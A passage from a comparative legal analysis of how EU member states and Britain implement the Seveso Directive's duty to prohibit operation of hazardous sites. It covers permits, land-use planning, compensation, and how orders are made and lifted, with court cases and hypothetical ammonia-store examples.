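A similar method could work for Article 19. An authority could publish a list of failures that it will treat as seriously deficient unless the operator proves otherwise, and keep the general test for unlisted dangers. Romania's exception for temporary faults already works much like this for one kind of failure. The authority would still need to explain each decision, as British law requires even without a list. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), which Britain adopted to implement the Directive while it was an EU member, keep the phrase "seriously deficient" and require the authority to give reasons in every prohibition notice. If authorities published those reasons, inspectors and companies could learn from earlier cases what counts as seriously deficient, although this would take a long time in a country that rarely issues prohibitions.

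### The chlorine and ammonia sites

In Romania, the chlorine company's missing safety report would immediately meet an organisational criterion. Prohibition would still be optional, and the rule against unjustified harm to the operator's business would be a reason to allow another month. If the company had never analysed its risks, it would also meet a second criterion.

None of Norway's headings mentions missing documents. Two years without a safety report might count as a serious system deviation. Otherwise, the authorities could set a deadline for the report and, if the company missed it, treat that as a deficiency the company had not followed up. The Belgian respondent would presumably regard this as a paper problem and choose more frequent visits.

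Two of the Romanian criteria closely fit the ammonia site, where seven of the ten gas detectors do not work: the one on faulty safety equipment, and the one on measures identified in the company's own safety report, which describes all ten detectors. The company could still avoid a prohibition under the first criterion, perhaps by showing that replacements will arrive within the week and, until then, stationing a worker with a portable detector beside the shut-off valves during every delivery. The inspector would have to judge whether one worker can close the valves as quickly as the automatic system did, and what would happen if the tank leaked at night. If the company can say only that it has ordered new detectors, the authority should prohibit use of at least the part of the site that the detectors protect.

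Norwegian inspectors would first have to find out why the detectors failed. If nobody had tested them for two years, the fault would lie in the maintenance system, and "serious system deviation" would be a fair description. If a power surge had damaged them the night before, the authorities would be more likely to set a short deadline and prohibit use if the company missed it. The site could then operate for some days with most of its detectors not working. The Directive permits this only if the remaining measures are not seriously deficient.

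The German respondent's authority would have a strong technical case here, with test results that an outside expert could confirm. The Belgian respondent might still count seven broken detectors as one specific deficiency, and the decision would depend on what else was wrong with the company.

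## Prohibition orders and operating permits

Suppose an authority has decided that seven broken gas detectors leave the ammonia site's measures seriously deficient. It now needs a legal instrument to stop the site from operating. If national law requires an operating permit, the authority may be able to choose between issuing a prohibition order, which leaves the permit in place, and suspending or revoking the permit. If national law requires no permit, the authority can only issue a prohibition order.

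Article 19 obliges the member state to stop the use of the site but leaves the form of the decision, a prohibition order or a revocation of the operating permit, to national law. The form matters to the company because it can restart under its old permit when an order ends, but has to apply for a new one after a revocation. The grounds, time limits and rules on compensation may also differ.

### Permits in the 2021 survey

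Domján asked national authorities three questions about this. The slides present the answers as charts, and the figures below follow the order of each chart's legend.

| Question | Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues a comprehensive operating permit? | The Seveso authority, with conditions about dangerous substances | 7 |
| | Another authority, with such conditions | 6 |
| | Another authority, without such conditions | 3 |
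| | Other | 3 |
| Who can initiate a prohibition? | The Seveso inspectorate | 10 |
| | Another Seveso authority | 2 |
| | Both | 5 |
| | Other | 2 |
| What legal form does a prohibition take? | A decision by the Seveso authority | 10 |
| | Such a decision, or suspension or revocation of the permit | 5 |
| | Such a decision, and prosecution in court | 2 |
| | Suspension or revocation of the permit only | 1 |
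| | Other | 2 |

Thirteen of the 19 respondents to the first question reported a permit with conditions about dangerous substances. But only six of 20 reported suspending or revoking the permit as a way to prohibit operation, and five of those six can also use a separate decision. At least seven respondents therefore have a permit with such conditions but did not report suspending or revoking it as a way to prohibit operation.

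One practical reason may be that another authority issues the permit in nine cases, so a Seveso authority that wants it suspended has to persuade a different office. By contrast, the Seveso inspectorate can initiate a prohibition in 15 of 19 cases, alone or alongside another Seveso authority. In three cases the permit has no hazard conditions, so a company with broken gas detectors might still be complying with it in full.

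The survey did not offer "no permit" as an answer, so a country that requires none would presumably have answered "other". The survey therefore shows little about how prohibition works in such countries. Its figures may also be out of date, since the European Commission's research service (JRC, 2024) listed a newer survey of permitting practices on the same working group's agenda.

### Germany

Germany's Federal Immission Control Act (Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz) regulates pollution and other dangers from industrial installations. Section 20(1a) contains the Seveso duty for installations that need a permit (Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, 2026). The authority must prohibit their operation, wholly or partly, "as long as and to the extent that" the operator's measures against major accidents are *eindeutig unzureichend*, or clearly inadequate. The section also repeats Article 19's rules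 on ignored inspection findings and late documents.

The Directive has no equivalent of the German wording "as long as and to the extent that". Under that wording, if the broken detectors protect only the unloading bay, the duty to prohibit covers only the bay. Once the company has replaced them, there are no longer grounds for the order. The German duty is also limited to installations used in business, although few other sites are likely to hold 50 tonnes of ammonia.

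The German test differs from the English text of the Directive. The English "seriously deficient" is about how bad the measures are, while the German "clearly inadequate" is about how obvious it is that they fall short. The difference comes from the German version of the Directive, which uses *eindeutig unzureichend* (European Parliament and Council, 2012).

The two tests would usually give the same result. If seven out of ten detectors are dead, the fault is both serious and obvious. The tests could give different results for a hidden fault, such as a hazard analysis that underestimates how far an ammonia cloud would travel. If the mistake left a school out of the emergency plan, it would be serious, but two experts might argue about the calculation for months, and the operator could tell a German court that the fault was not clear.

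That argument should not succeed on the wording alone. All language versions of EU law carry equal weight, and where they differ, courts look at the purpose of the rule, which here is to prevent major accidents. The German wording may still lead authorities to wait for strong evidence, although the German survey respondent did not give it as a reason for preferring technical grounds.

A permit gives the German authority further grounds for stopping a site. Suppose the ammonia company's permit requires it to test its detectors every month, and it skips a test. Under section 20(1), the authority may prohibit operation until the company does the test. It does not have to show that the company's measures are clearly inadequate. It may also prohibit operation if the company ignores a later order or a specific duty in a regulation. The authority must prohibit operation if the breach causes an immediate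 danger to human health or an immediate and considerable danger to the environment.

Under Section 20(3), the authority may forbid an operator or manager to continue running an installation if facts show that the person cannot be relied on to obey environmental law and the public good requires the ban. The operator can then apply to have someone reliable run the site. This power could address some of the bad management that is hard to fit under a technical test, although the authority again needs facts it can prove.

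The permit remains valid while an order under section 20(1a) stands, but the company cannot use it for whatever the order covers. A long closure could still end the permit, because under section 18 a permit lapses when the installation has not operated for more than three years, with no exception for shutdowns the authority ordered. If the authority closed the whole ammonia store on 1 March 2027 and it was still shut in April 2030, the company would probably need a new permit, unless the authority had extended the three-year period for an important reason.

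Revoking a permit is harder than prohibiting operation. Section 21 allows revocation on only five grounds, including breach of a permit condition, new facts that would have justified refusing the permit, and the need to prevent serious harm to the common good. The authority must also revoke the permit within a year of learning the relevant facts, while a prohibition under Section 20(1a) has no such time limit.

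Compensation is another reason for the authority not to revoke the permit. If it revokes a permit because of new facts, a change in the law or serious harm to the common good, the company can claim for losses it suffered by relying on the permit, to the extent that its reliance deserves protection. For example, the company might have a claim if the authority revoked the permit because new research showed that the steel in the company's tank cracks in contact with ammonia. It would have no claim under section 21 if the authority revoked the permit because the company had skipped its detector tests. Section 20, under which the authority can prohibit operation, does not provide for compensation.

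In German law, section 25(1a) repeats the duty to prohibit, in almost the same words, for Seveso installations that need no permit. The authority therefore has to stop the operation of a permit-free tank with clearly inadequate safety measures, just as it would for a licensed one. If an establishment contains both kinds of installation, an authority that wants to close all of it would presumably have to use both sections.

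Before building and filling a permit-free tank, however, a company must notify the authority under section 23a, and it may start only when the authority has told it that the project needs no permit. The authority has two months from receiving the notice and the necessary documents to decide whether the tank would be too close to homes or other protected places, or would considerably increase the hazard. If so, the company normally needs a special major-accident permit. The authority has seven months to decide on a permit for a new installation and can extend this by three months. If a company skips the notice or operates without the special permit, the authority may prohibit operation on that ground alone.

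The burden of justification therefore shifts from the operator to the authority when a German site opens. An applicant gets the special permit, for example, only if the site is certain to meet the legal requirements. Once the site is running, the authority has to establish that the operator's measures are clearly inadequate to prohibit operation, even though the Directive places the burden of proof on the operator.

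### France

In France, Seveso sites belong to a wider category of "classified installations", industrial sites that can endanger people or the environment. According to *Classified Installations for Environmental Protection (ICPE)* (Chaumette, 2025), France implemented the Directive notably through its Environment Code and an order of 26 May 2014. The operator normally needs an environmental authorisation from the prefect, the state's representative in the area, so it has to justify the project before starting.

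If the operator later breaks the rules, the prefect serves a formal notice (*mise en demeure*) that sets a deadline, and may suspend operation if the operator misses it. The prefect's case is then fairly simple to prove, because the notice specified what the operator had to do and an inspector can check whether the operator has done it. A suspension stops the site without cancelling the authorisation, so the operator can restart once it has complied.

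A company whose operations are suspended because it missed a deadline has a weak claim to compensation for lost production. It would probably have to show that the suspension was unlawful.

France, like Finland and Italy, sets a deadline before prohibiting operation, which conflicts with Article 19 if the measures are already seriously deficient. The prefect can also order urgent measures against serious and imminent danger, but this power would not cover every seriously deficient site.

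### Great Britain

Great Britain has no operating licence for major-accident hazards. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) notes that the 2015 regulations implement most of the Directive and that separate legislation covers land-use planning. Under that legislation, a site needs consent to keep hazardous substances. Some sites also hold environmental permits. The 2015 regulations let an operator reuse information from its permit documents in its safety report, but they do not make the permit a condition of running the site.

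Britain kept the duty to prohibit after Brexit. Under regulation 23 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, as they stood in May 2024, the authority still "must" prohibit operation where measures are seriously deficient, and "may" do so where documents are missing. The amendments for leaving the EU made smaller changes, such as replacing references to member states. But the duty is now less secure, because the Directive no longer binds Britain. Ministers or Parliament could change "must" to "may", and the Commission could not take them to court.

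British law is stricter than the Directive about starting up. Under regulation 9(7), the operator of a new upper-tier site must not begin construction or operation until it has received the authority's conclusions on its safety report. The same applies before a modification that changes the site's inventory of dangerous substances. The Directive contains no such express ban. A British operator must therefore wait for the authority, which the regulations require only to respond within "a reasonable period".

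The ban ends when the company receives the authority's conclusions, whatever they are, so this is still not a licence. Suppose the authority tells the ammonia company in its conclusions that its alarm system is weak and that it should install a better one within six months. Regulation 9(7) then no longer stops the company from opening. To keep the site shut, the authority must serve a prohibition notice under regulation 23, which it can do only if the measures are seriously deficient or a required document is missing.

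Like the 1996 directive, Regulation 22 also lets the authority choose between sending its conclusions to the operator and prohibiting operation. This probably matters little in practice, since a British prohibition notice must give reasons.

A lower-tier company has no safety report, so it does not have to wait for the authority to examine one. It must notify the authority and must write and keep a prevention policy, but it does not have to submit the policy. British law goes further than the Directive by requiring every operator, including those of lower-tier sites, to carry out its policy through a full safety management system.

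Under regulation 5(2), the operator must show that it has taken all necessary measures. To prohibit operation, the authority must state its reasons and be ready to defend them on appeal. A prohibition notice does not suspend an operating permit, because the regulations do not grant one. Regulation 23 does not affect planning consent or an environmental permit, and it does not provide for compensation. The authority can withdraw a notice in writing, and the operator can then restart without a new application.

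### Does the power need a licence behind it?

Under German and British law, an authority can stop a site even when there is no licence to withdraw. Section 25(1a) in Germany applies to installations that have no permit, and regulation 23 in Britain applies where no operating licence exists. The prohibition order itself bans operation, whether or not anyone gave permission earlier.

A more careful argument is that the authority can prohibit operation even where no licence is required, but will often act too late or miss the site. A licence could help by giving the authority a list of operators, a check before operation starts, conditions to enforce, and a rule that nobody may operate without permission. How much each adds depends on what notification and inspection already do.

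The list of sites that licensing would produce adds least, because every Seveso operator already has to notify the authority, and the directive requires each inspection plan to list the establishments it covers. Member states also report the operator's name, the site's address and its activities to the Commission, which keeps a database for authorised users. A company that hides 60 tonnes of ammonia from a notification system would probably not apply for a licence either. Inspectors would have to find it through a complaint, an accident or a visit to a neighbouring site.

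A licence requirement makes more difference once inspectors have found such a company. In Germany, the authority should as a rule shut down an installation that lacks a required permit. The Bavarian administrative court VG Würzburg interpreted this rule strictly in *Vermutung eines ungenehmigten Anlagenbetriebs* (2020), a waste case rather than a Seveso one. The authority can refrain from closure only if the installation obviously qualifies for a permit and granting it is a formality that will happen soon. The company therefore cannot stay open by arguing that its installation is probably safe.

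VG Würzburg held in *Stilllegung einer Anlage zur zeitweiligen Lagerung von Abfällen* (2021) that a closure order of this kind stops the installation and forbids a restart, with no time limit on the restart ban. Section 20(1a), by contrast, allows a prohibition only while the measures are clearly inadequate.

Article 19 allows authorities to prohibit use when an operator has not submitted required documents. This has a similar effect to requiring a licence, but authorities that are reluctant to act on paperwork problems may not use the power. A legislature could address this without introducing a licence by making prohibition the normal response to a missing notification.

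A licence lets an authority keep a new site shut because of a doubt that would not justify closing it later, which a notification system cannot easily do. If a site's measures are inadequate but not seriously deficient, as at the ammonia store with the weak alarm system, a licensing authority can refuse permission, or grant it on condition that the company installs a better alarm before the first delivery. An authority with only a prohibition power has to let the site open and follow up with a corrective order.

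Checking a site before it opens is useful because faults are usually cheaper to fix then. Its tanks are still empty, so they endanger nobody, and no customers are waiting for products such as ammonia. But the benefit depends on what the licensing authority examines. Three respondents to the survey reported permits without hazard conditions, which may not help at all. Even the German check on permit-free installations focuses on distance and increased hazard, so a company with a poor maintenance system could pass it.

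Permit conditions are useful mainly because breaches are easy to prove. An inspector who finds that a company skipped a monthly test required by its permit does not have to argue about what "seriously" means. An authority can also set such requirements without a permit. Under sections 24 and 25 of the German Act, it can issue an order to the operator of a permit-free installation and may prohibit operation if the operator disobeys. The German Major Accidents Ordinance, in the text published by LANUK, an environmental agency in North Rhine-Westphalia, also lets the authority impose upper-tier duties on an individual lower-tier site where necessary to prevent accidents or limit their effects. These duties could include writing a safety report.

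A prohibition order depends on someone examining the site and seeing a need for it, whereas permit conditions and general regulations apply from the first day. General regulations, however, cannot specify how many gas detectors a particular storage facility should have. The operator's safety report can partly fill that gap where failure to carry out the measures it identifies is a ground for prohibition, as in Romania.

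The best argument for requiring a licence is that new sites stay shut until the authority deals with their applications. If an office loses half its inspectors and falls a year behind, the companies waiting to open have every reason to complain about the backlog. An authority that can only prohibit operation has to act to stop a new site from opening, and if it falls behind, the people at risk may not know that nobody has checked the site.

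Britain has adopted part of this rule without requiring a licence. A new upper-tier site cannot open until the authority has examined its safety report, so a delay by the authority postpones the opening instead of exposing the neighbours to an unexamined site. Other countries could copy this easily, because the Directive already requires the authority to send its conclusions before a new upper-tier site opens.

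Neither rule adds much control over a site that is already running. A German company with an open-ended permit can continue to operate even if nobody inspects it for five years, and so can a British company with no permit. A permit would change this only if it expired and the company had to justify its operation again. Otherwise, both countries rely on inspectors to find faults and on the authority's willingness to issue an order.

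A permit can make an unsafe site harder to close. The German rules on revocation protect companies that invested in reliance on a permit, which is fair, but they limit the grounds for revocation, set a deadline and sometimes require compensation. An authority with no other power would have to satisfy these rules before it could stop the use of a dangerous tank, and courts do annul permit decisions. Germany avoids the problem by giving the authority a separate duty to prohibit unsafe operation, and the survey suggests that many other countries do the same. The prohibition power is therefore harder to do without than the permit.

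This comparison covers only what the laws allow. The survey did not compare accidents or prohibitions in countries with and without permits, so it cannot show whether sites with permits are safer. A permit would probably add most at a British lower-tier site, where a company can notify the authority, write a policy that it keeps on file, and fill a 150-tonne ammonia tank before anyone from the authority has seen the tank. If the first inspection came three years later, the Directive's default interval for lower-tier sites, the authority could still prohibit the tank's use, but neighbours would have lived beside an unchecked tank until then.

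## Prohibition orders and land-use control

A tank in perfect order can still be too close to people's homes. Article 13 of the Directive addresses this, mostly through planning decisions. Land-use control entered EU law in 1996. A recital to that year's directive cites the accidents at Bhopal and Mexico City, which had shown the danger of having hazardous sites close to homes (Council of the European Union, 1996).

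### What Article 13 requires

Member states must control where new establishments go, how existing ones change, and what others build near them. The last category includes homes, public places and transport routes that could cause a major accident, or make one more likely or more harmful. For the ammonia store, planners would consider the location before the company builds, review the site again when it adds the second tank, and check any housing scheme next to it.

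Planning policies must "take account of the need", in the long term, for appropriate safety distances between establishments and homes, public buildings, recreational areas and, "as far as possible", major transport routes. For existing establishments, policies must also take account of the need for additional technical measures, so that the risks to people and the environment do not increase.

The Directive does not set safety distances in metres. Earlier European Commission guidance reviewed three ways of setting them: tables of fixed distances, a consequence-based approach and a risk-based approach. A consequence-based distance depends on how far the effects of an accident would reach, and a risk-based distance also depends on how likely the accident is. A reliable shut-off system might therefore shorten the distance more in a country that uses the risk-based approach.

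Planners usually cannot work out these distances alone, so the European Union requires consultation procedures that give them information from the operator and technical advice. A lower-tier operator must provide this information only if the competent authority requests it.

### A well-run site with new neighbours

Article 19's duty to prohibit depends on the operator's safety measures. Article 13 concerns the distance between the site and the people around it, and planners only have to take the need for that distance into account. A badly maintained refinery on an empty coast can therefore fail Article 19's test even though its location satisfies Article 13.

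Suppose the ammonia store now holds up to 260 tonnes and has an excellent safety record. When it opened, the nearest house was 600 metres away. The council has since allowed a developer to build 80 homes, some only 150 metres from the tanks, although the national method gives an appropriate distance of 300 metres. Inspectors find nothing wrong at the store.

The store's closeness to homes should not by itself make its measures seriously deficient. The operator neither built nor approved the homes. If closeness were enough, a council could force a chemical works to close by approving a housing estate beside it. The words "in the long term" in Article 13 would also mean very little, because every site within the safety distance from homes would have to close at once.

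The opposing argument starts from the operator's duty under Article 5 to take all necessary measures. Which measures are necessary depends partly on who would breathe the ammonia. A valve that staff can close by hand in ten minutes may be adequate among fields but not with 80 families nearby. This is a good argument for requiring a faster valve, and Article 13's reference to additional technical measures supports it. The authority can ask for a review of the safety report because the surroundings have changed, and then require the improvement. If the company refuses, its measures may become seriously deficient even though its equipment has not changed.

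The decision is harder if the only effective measure is to store much less. Cutting the maximum from 260 tonnes to 60 would limit the size of a release but might ruin the business. Article 5 does not exclude such a measure, but Article 13 refers to technical measures that stop risks from increasing, and does not require an existing site to become as safe as one at the proper distance. If the authority closed the store because the company refused to give up most of its stock, it would mainly be correcting the council's mistake at the company's expense.

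### Romania's location criteria

Two of Romania's criteria for prohibition concern location, and neither is met by closeness alone. According to *Seveso prohibition of use in Romania*, the first applies when an existing establishment remains incompatible with its surroundings because someone, presumably the operator, has not met the additional technical requirements that the authorities set. The second applies when the operator changes the site, the process or the substances without following the rules on modifications, and the change leaves too little distance to the site's neighbours.

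The first criterion fits the reading of Article 19 given above. The Romanian authorities would have a ground for prohibition if they told the ammonia company to install automatic valves because of the new homes and it failed to do so, but not if it installed the valves and the homes were still too close. The criterion sets no minimum importance for the missing measure, so in minor cases it may go further than the Directive's duty to prohibit.

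The second criterion applies when an operator brings the hazard closer to its neighbours, for example by adding a tank on the side facing nearby homes. The Directive only requires the operator to inform the authorities before the change. Romania is stricter and requires the operator to wait until the authorities have validated its revised documents.

### The garden centre in Darmstadt

In *Land Hessen v Franz Mücksch OHG* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the 1996 version of Article 13. The company Franz Mücksch wanted to build a garden centre in Darmstadt, Germany, on land used by a scrap recycler. A Merck chemical plant that used chlorine was about 250 metres away, and shops, workshops and a hotel already surrounded the plot. The area had no development plan, and the German Building Code required the city to permit a project that fitted in with its surroundings. The city gave preliminary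 permission without assessing the distance to the plant.

Merck objected. An operator has good reason to oppose new neighbours, since it may later have to pay for extra safety measures to protect them. An expert report then found that the whole plot was within the area where Merck's plant was a potential hazard.

Merck argued that the Directive ruled out any such project inside the appropriate distance. The CJEU disagreed, because the Directive only requires authorities to "take account" of the distance. They can also consider the substances involved, the likelihood and consequences of an accident, how heavily the public would use the new building, how easily emergency teams could work there, and socio-economic factors. But national law cannot oblige a city to grant permission when nobody has properly assessed the hazard, either in a plan or in the individual decision. The duty to take account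 of the distance applies even to an authority that has no discretion under national law.

The court's reading of "in the long term" matters most for the ammonia store. It found that the phrase implies "a certain respect for the status quo", so planners cannot impose a distance on developments that already existed when they first set it. Where buildings are already too close, the distance is a goal for the future. The court was interpreting a planning rule and did not decide when an authority may prohibit a site from operating. Still, this reading would be difficult to reconcile with closing a well-run store at once because of a newly calculated distance.

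Germany's Federal Administrative Court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2012), applied the ruling in a parallel case about the same garden centre and set out a two-step test. The authority first works out the appropriate distance from accident-related factors alone, so the jobs a garden centre would create do not count at this step. If the project is inside that distance, the authority then decides whether social, ecological or economic reasons are strong enough to allow it anyway.

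The lower court had approved the garden centre largely because other shops were almost as close to Merck. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht rejected this reasoning because it ignored the additional people an accident would endanger. It also held that if the appropriate distance around a site is still intact, the authority must normally refuse the first building that would encroach on it. Under that test, the council should probably have refused the homes beside the ammonia store. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht sent the garden centre case back to the lower court, which had not established the appropriate distance.

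When setting a safety distance, authorities may count technical measures that make an accident less likely or less harmful, provided they can require the operator to take them. A storage site with automatic valves may therefore need less distance than one with manual valves. But a distance based on ten working gas detectors is too short once seven of them have failed.

### France's plans for existing neighbours

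In Darmstadt, the authorities could still refuse permission. France has also tried to protect people who already live too close to hazardous sites. After the 2001 explosion at the AZF plant in Toulouse, a law of 30 July 2003 created technological risk prevention plans (*plans de prévention des risques technologiques*). According to "Plans de prévention des risques", a deputy's written question in the Assemblée nationale, the government intended to launch these plans in four waves from 2006.

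A plan can restrict new building, provide for land measures such as buying out homes, and require protective works on homes that remain. Twenty years after the law, AMARIS, an association of French local authorities, counted 378 approved plans covering 800 municipalities. Nine million people live in the areas concerned, although many presumably live well outside the danger zones.

AMARIS (2024) reviewed the plans and considers the reduction of risk at industrial sites an undeniable success, but finds the results of land measures affecting residents more mixed. AMARIS represents local authorities, which would benefit from more state funding, but the Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, is also critical. It describes the plans' implementation as unfinished and says the measures they prescribe have not been sufficiently carried out.

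Figures for the Rhône department, which includes the chemical industry south of Lyon, show how slowly the state pays. The regional environment office, DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2026), reports ten plans in force in 2025. The state had committed just over €41 million to land measures and paid nearly €20 million, including a little over €3.6 million that year. At that rate, paying the rest would take about six more years. A court case or a flaw in a plan can add to the delay. One plan was annulled in 2018 and not approved again until September 2025.

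Residents have to arrange the works on their own homes. According to a question in the Assemblée nationale, many residents under plans approved before 2016 have until 1 January 2027, when tax support for the works is also due to end. In a separate question, another deputy warned that the state was gradually withdrawing its funding. His constituency includes Saint-Fons, where an accident at the Elkem site killed two workers in December 2025.

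Reducing risk at the source probably went better because it involves fewer people. The authorities can require one company to improve its plant, but strengthening or buying hundreds of homes takes public money and the households' cooperation.

### Hazardous substances consent and the Wolverhampton case

In Britain, hazardous substances consent is a planning permission to keep specified dangerous substances at a particular site, up to a specified quantity. It concerns whether that quantity is acceptable there, so a company can have consent and still manage the substances badly.

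The consent also affects neighbouring land. HSE advises councils on building in zones around hazardous sites, and in Wolverhampton it suggested amending a gas company's consent to shrink the zones. This implies that the zones depend on the quantity the consent allows. A company with consent for 100 tonnes that keeps only 30 may therefore be preventing housing nearby unnecessarily.

In August 2008, Wolverhampton City Council approved four blocks of student accommodation, with 668 bedrooms, about 95 metres from a liquefied petroleum gas site run by Carvers. HSE had advised against permission on safety grounds, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *The Health & Safety Executive v Wolverhampton City Council & Anor* (2010). The council took no safety advice of its own and did not tell HSE about its decision. HSE found out more than four months later, when work on three blocks was well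 advanced. Work had not started on the fourth, block D, which was the closest to the gas.

At a meeting in April 2009, HSE listed three options, each requiring compensation: revoke the permission for the blocks in the two zones nearest the gas, move Carvers, or reduce its stock and amend its consent. The list did not include a prohibition notice, and the problem was where the students would live rather than how Carvers ran its site. HSE mentioned that Tower Hamlets, in London, had revoked permission for homes beside a gasholder at high cost to the council. Wolverhampton's representative thought revocation very unlikely, also because of the cost.

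By then, revocation could have stopped only block D. Under section 97 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, a council can revoke or modify a planning permission, but this does not affect building work already done. The Court of Appeal held that the council had acted irrationally by never considering an order for block D alone, and told it to reconsider. A majority of the court also held that the council could take into account the compensation it would owe the developer.

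HSE appealed on the question of compensation and lost. In *The Health and Safety Executive v Wolverhampton City Council* (2012), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that a public authority must generally consider what its actions cost the public and whether it could achieve the same aim more cheaply. The court described section 97 as a power to "buy back" a permission, so the price is relevant to the authority's decision.

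This rule is sensible for a power that a council may choose not to use, but it lets a council that has put people too close to a gas site treat the cost of correcting its mistake as a reason to leave them there. The reasoning does not apply to a prohibition notice for seriously deficient measures. That notice is mandatory, so the authority cannot let a dangerous gas site stay open just because closure would be expensive.

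### Who pays

The cost falls on different people depending on which tool an authority uses:

| Tool | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Refusing permission for new homes (England) | The landowner, who gets no compensation |
| Revoking permission before the building is finished (England) | The council, which compensates the developer |
| Reducing a site's hazardous substances consent (as discussed in Wolverhampton) | The council, which compensates the operator |
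| Land measures affecting homes near a site (France) | The state, at least in part |
| Protective works on homes (France) | Residents, with tax support |
| Additional technical measures at the site | The operator |
| Prohibition order | The operator, through lost business |

A planning authority can act most cheaply before it grants permission. In England, Wolverhampton would have owed no compensation for refusing permission for the student blocks, but could have owed a great deal for revoking it a year later. Councils therefore have a strong reason to listen to safety advice early, although a council that approves a building may not expect to pay for the consequences.

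Once homes have been built near a hazardous site, authorities tend to prefer the remedy that someone else will pay for. HSE pressed Wolverhampton council to revoke the planning permission at the council's expense. The council's lawyers preferred moving Carvers, by compulsion if necessary, and the council suggested that HSE could pursue this itself. Students moved into the three finished blocks while HSE and the council were still arguing.

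An authority in this position could be tempted to describe a planning problem as a serious deficiency in the operator's measures, because under the British rules it pays no compensation for a lawful prohibition order. The operator would have a good appeal if it could show that it had taken every measure the authority reasonably required. Even if the order were upheld, other companies might conclude that a good safety record would not protect them from a similar order when the council next planned housing nearby.

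The opposite mistake is to let a site's safety measures slip because a planning solution is expected. Moving the homes or the ammonia store could take years. Until then, the 80 families depend on the store's valves and gas detectors, so a fault that an authority might tolerate for a week at a store in open country could justify stopping deliveries to this one the same day.

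## How an order is made, contested and lifted

An inspector who wants to stop deliveries to the ammonia store the same day needs a finding that will hold up on appeal, a decision on how much of the site to stop, and a way to stop it without causing an accident. Article 19 leaves all of this to national law. Romania has a procedure covering the process from inspection to restart, and a Belgian case shows that suspending a permit can involve much the same steps.

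### From the finding to the order

In Romania, officials would record the seven broken gas detectors at the store's unloading bay in a statement of findings and an inspection report. The record should identify each detector, the test gas, the time of the test and the employee who watched the test, because the company may replace the detectors overnight and later deny that they failed.

The inspectors must then decide whether to give the company a deadline. Dutch authorities sort violations by seriousness. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a category 1 violation, such as a possible ignition source in an area where an explosion could occur, creates a direct threat of a major accident. A category 2 violation poses no immediate threat, but the company has not taken sufficient measures. For instance, it may lack an up-to-date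 list of substances, which the fire brigade would need in an emergency. Inspectors acted immediately on the category 1 violations of 2015 and 2016. In most cases they stopped the company or the installation, or the company removed the threat itself.

These categories are quick to apply, but they do not replace Article 19's test. Seven failed detectors might well fall into category 2 when nothing is leaking, and the authority could still have a duty to prohibit use of the bay.

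The Dutch authorities' current joint strategy, *Landelijke handhavingsstrategie Seveso-inrichtingen* (Blad gemeenschappelijke regeling, 2026), treats repeated violations and an accumulation of violations as aggravating circumstances when setting the repair period. A company that let its detectors fail before can presumably expect less time. An earlier version was already in use when IMPEL (2014), a network of European environmental authorities, reviewed DCMR, the environmental regulator for the Rotterdam area. The reviewers approved of a strategy that all the Seveso authorities shared and that considered a company's willingness to comply. But they found DCMR's systems "quite rigid" and advised it to use more judgement to keep enforcement proportionate.

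Dutch authorities announce a prohibition to the company before imposing it, which gives the company a chance to point out mistakes. For example, the inspector may have tested detectors that the company had already replaced with new ones on the other side of the bay. The announcement also gives the company time to stop the dangerous part of its operation voluntarily, as several Dutch companies have done. But tankers can keep unloading in the meantime. The authority could reduce this risk by giving the ammonia company until the evening to respond and asking it to accept no deliveries until then.

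The order must also specify how much of the site has to stop. Authorities have reason to stop a single unit, since their evidence often concerns only that unit, the company loses less money, and the rest of the site can keep supplying the power, cooling and fire water that the stopped unit still needs.

However, an order that covers only one room can stop a whole company. After several Dutch agencies made an unannounced inspection at night, the labour inspectorate, then known as Inspectie SZW, prohibited the chemical company Organik Kimya from using its control room. *Overheid legt chemiebedrijf stil* reports that the inspectorate considered safety there wholly inadequate, mainly because the staff could not get out if something went wrong. The company had to stop, presumably because nobody could run the plant without the control room.

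The choice of the control room may also reflect which agency made the order. Inspectie SZW (2020) has its own enforcement policy for Seveso sites under the Working Conditions Act, so it would naturally base an order on danger to workers. Other agencies had found problems with waste water, storage and labelling at the same company. The company had already incurred two penalty payments, and DCMR had started separate proceedings.

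### Stopping without causing an accident

The Seveso accident happened at the ICMESA plant after it had shut down for the weekend. Workers had interrupted a batch and left the hot mixture in the reactor without stirring or cooling it. Several hours later, a runaway reaction began. At Bhopal, the toxic gas came from a storage tank at a plant that had stopped making the substance weeks earlier.

Stopping the feed to a reactor does not stop the reaction inside it. If that reaction gives off heat, staff have to keep cooling and stirring the mixture until it is stable. Some substances also become less stable the longer they stand. Pipes and vessels contract as they cool, and joints that were tight at operating temperature can start to leak. Staff carry out many shutdown steps by hand and seldom practise them. Restarting the plant involves similar risks.

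A storage site has a different problem, because emptying a tank can be dangerous. Suppose the authority prohibits any use of the ammonia tank, which holds 220 tonnes. The company would need eleven road tankers carrying 20 tonnes each to empty it, and staff would have to connect and disconnect a hose for each one at the bay where the detectors have failed. It would be safer to stop all loading and unloading, leave the ammonia where it is, and keep the tank's cooling, pressure relief and alarms working until the company has replaced the detectors. The order would have to expressly permit this storage if national law, like the Directive, counts keeping a substance in stock as use.

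An order should therefore list what has to continue as well as what has to stop. For a reactor, it might let the operator finish the current batch or bring it to a safe temperature. The Hungarian authority was right to arrange a safe shutdown at the leaking fertiliser plant before issuing its prohibition, because an inspector who orders staff to switch everything off may know the process less well than they do.

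A shutdown can also create danger at other sites. When Odfjell stopped its tank terminal in Rotterdam in July 2012, some customers that depended on it for chemicals risked having to shut down their own plants. PROCESS Worldwide's *Hazardous Goods Safety Shutdown of Rotterdam Petrochemical Terminal* reports that the terminal planned to keep supplying them under stricter safety measures, in cooperation with the local authorities. Companies can abuse this kind of exception, since almost any customer can claim to need a delivery urgently, so an authority should ask for evidence that the customer cannot stop its own plant safely in time.

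### Repair, evidence and restart

According to *Seveso prohibition of use in Romania*, the operator may repair the faults while the order is in force. A broadly worded order could prevent this by also banning test runs. The ammonia company cannot show that new detectors close the valves unless it can operate the valves, and a company with a faulty pump has to run the pump to test it. Test runs need their own conditions, such as using water or nitrogen instead of the dangerous substance.

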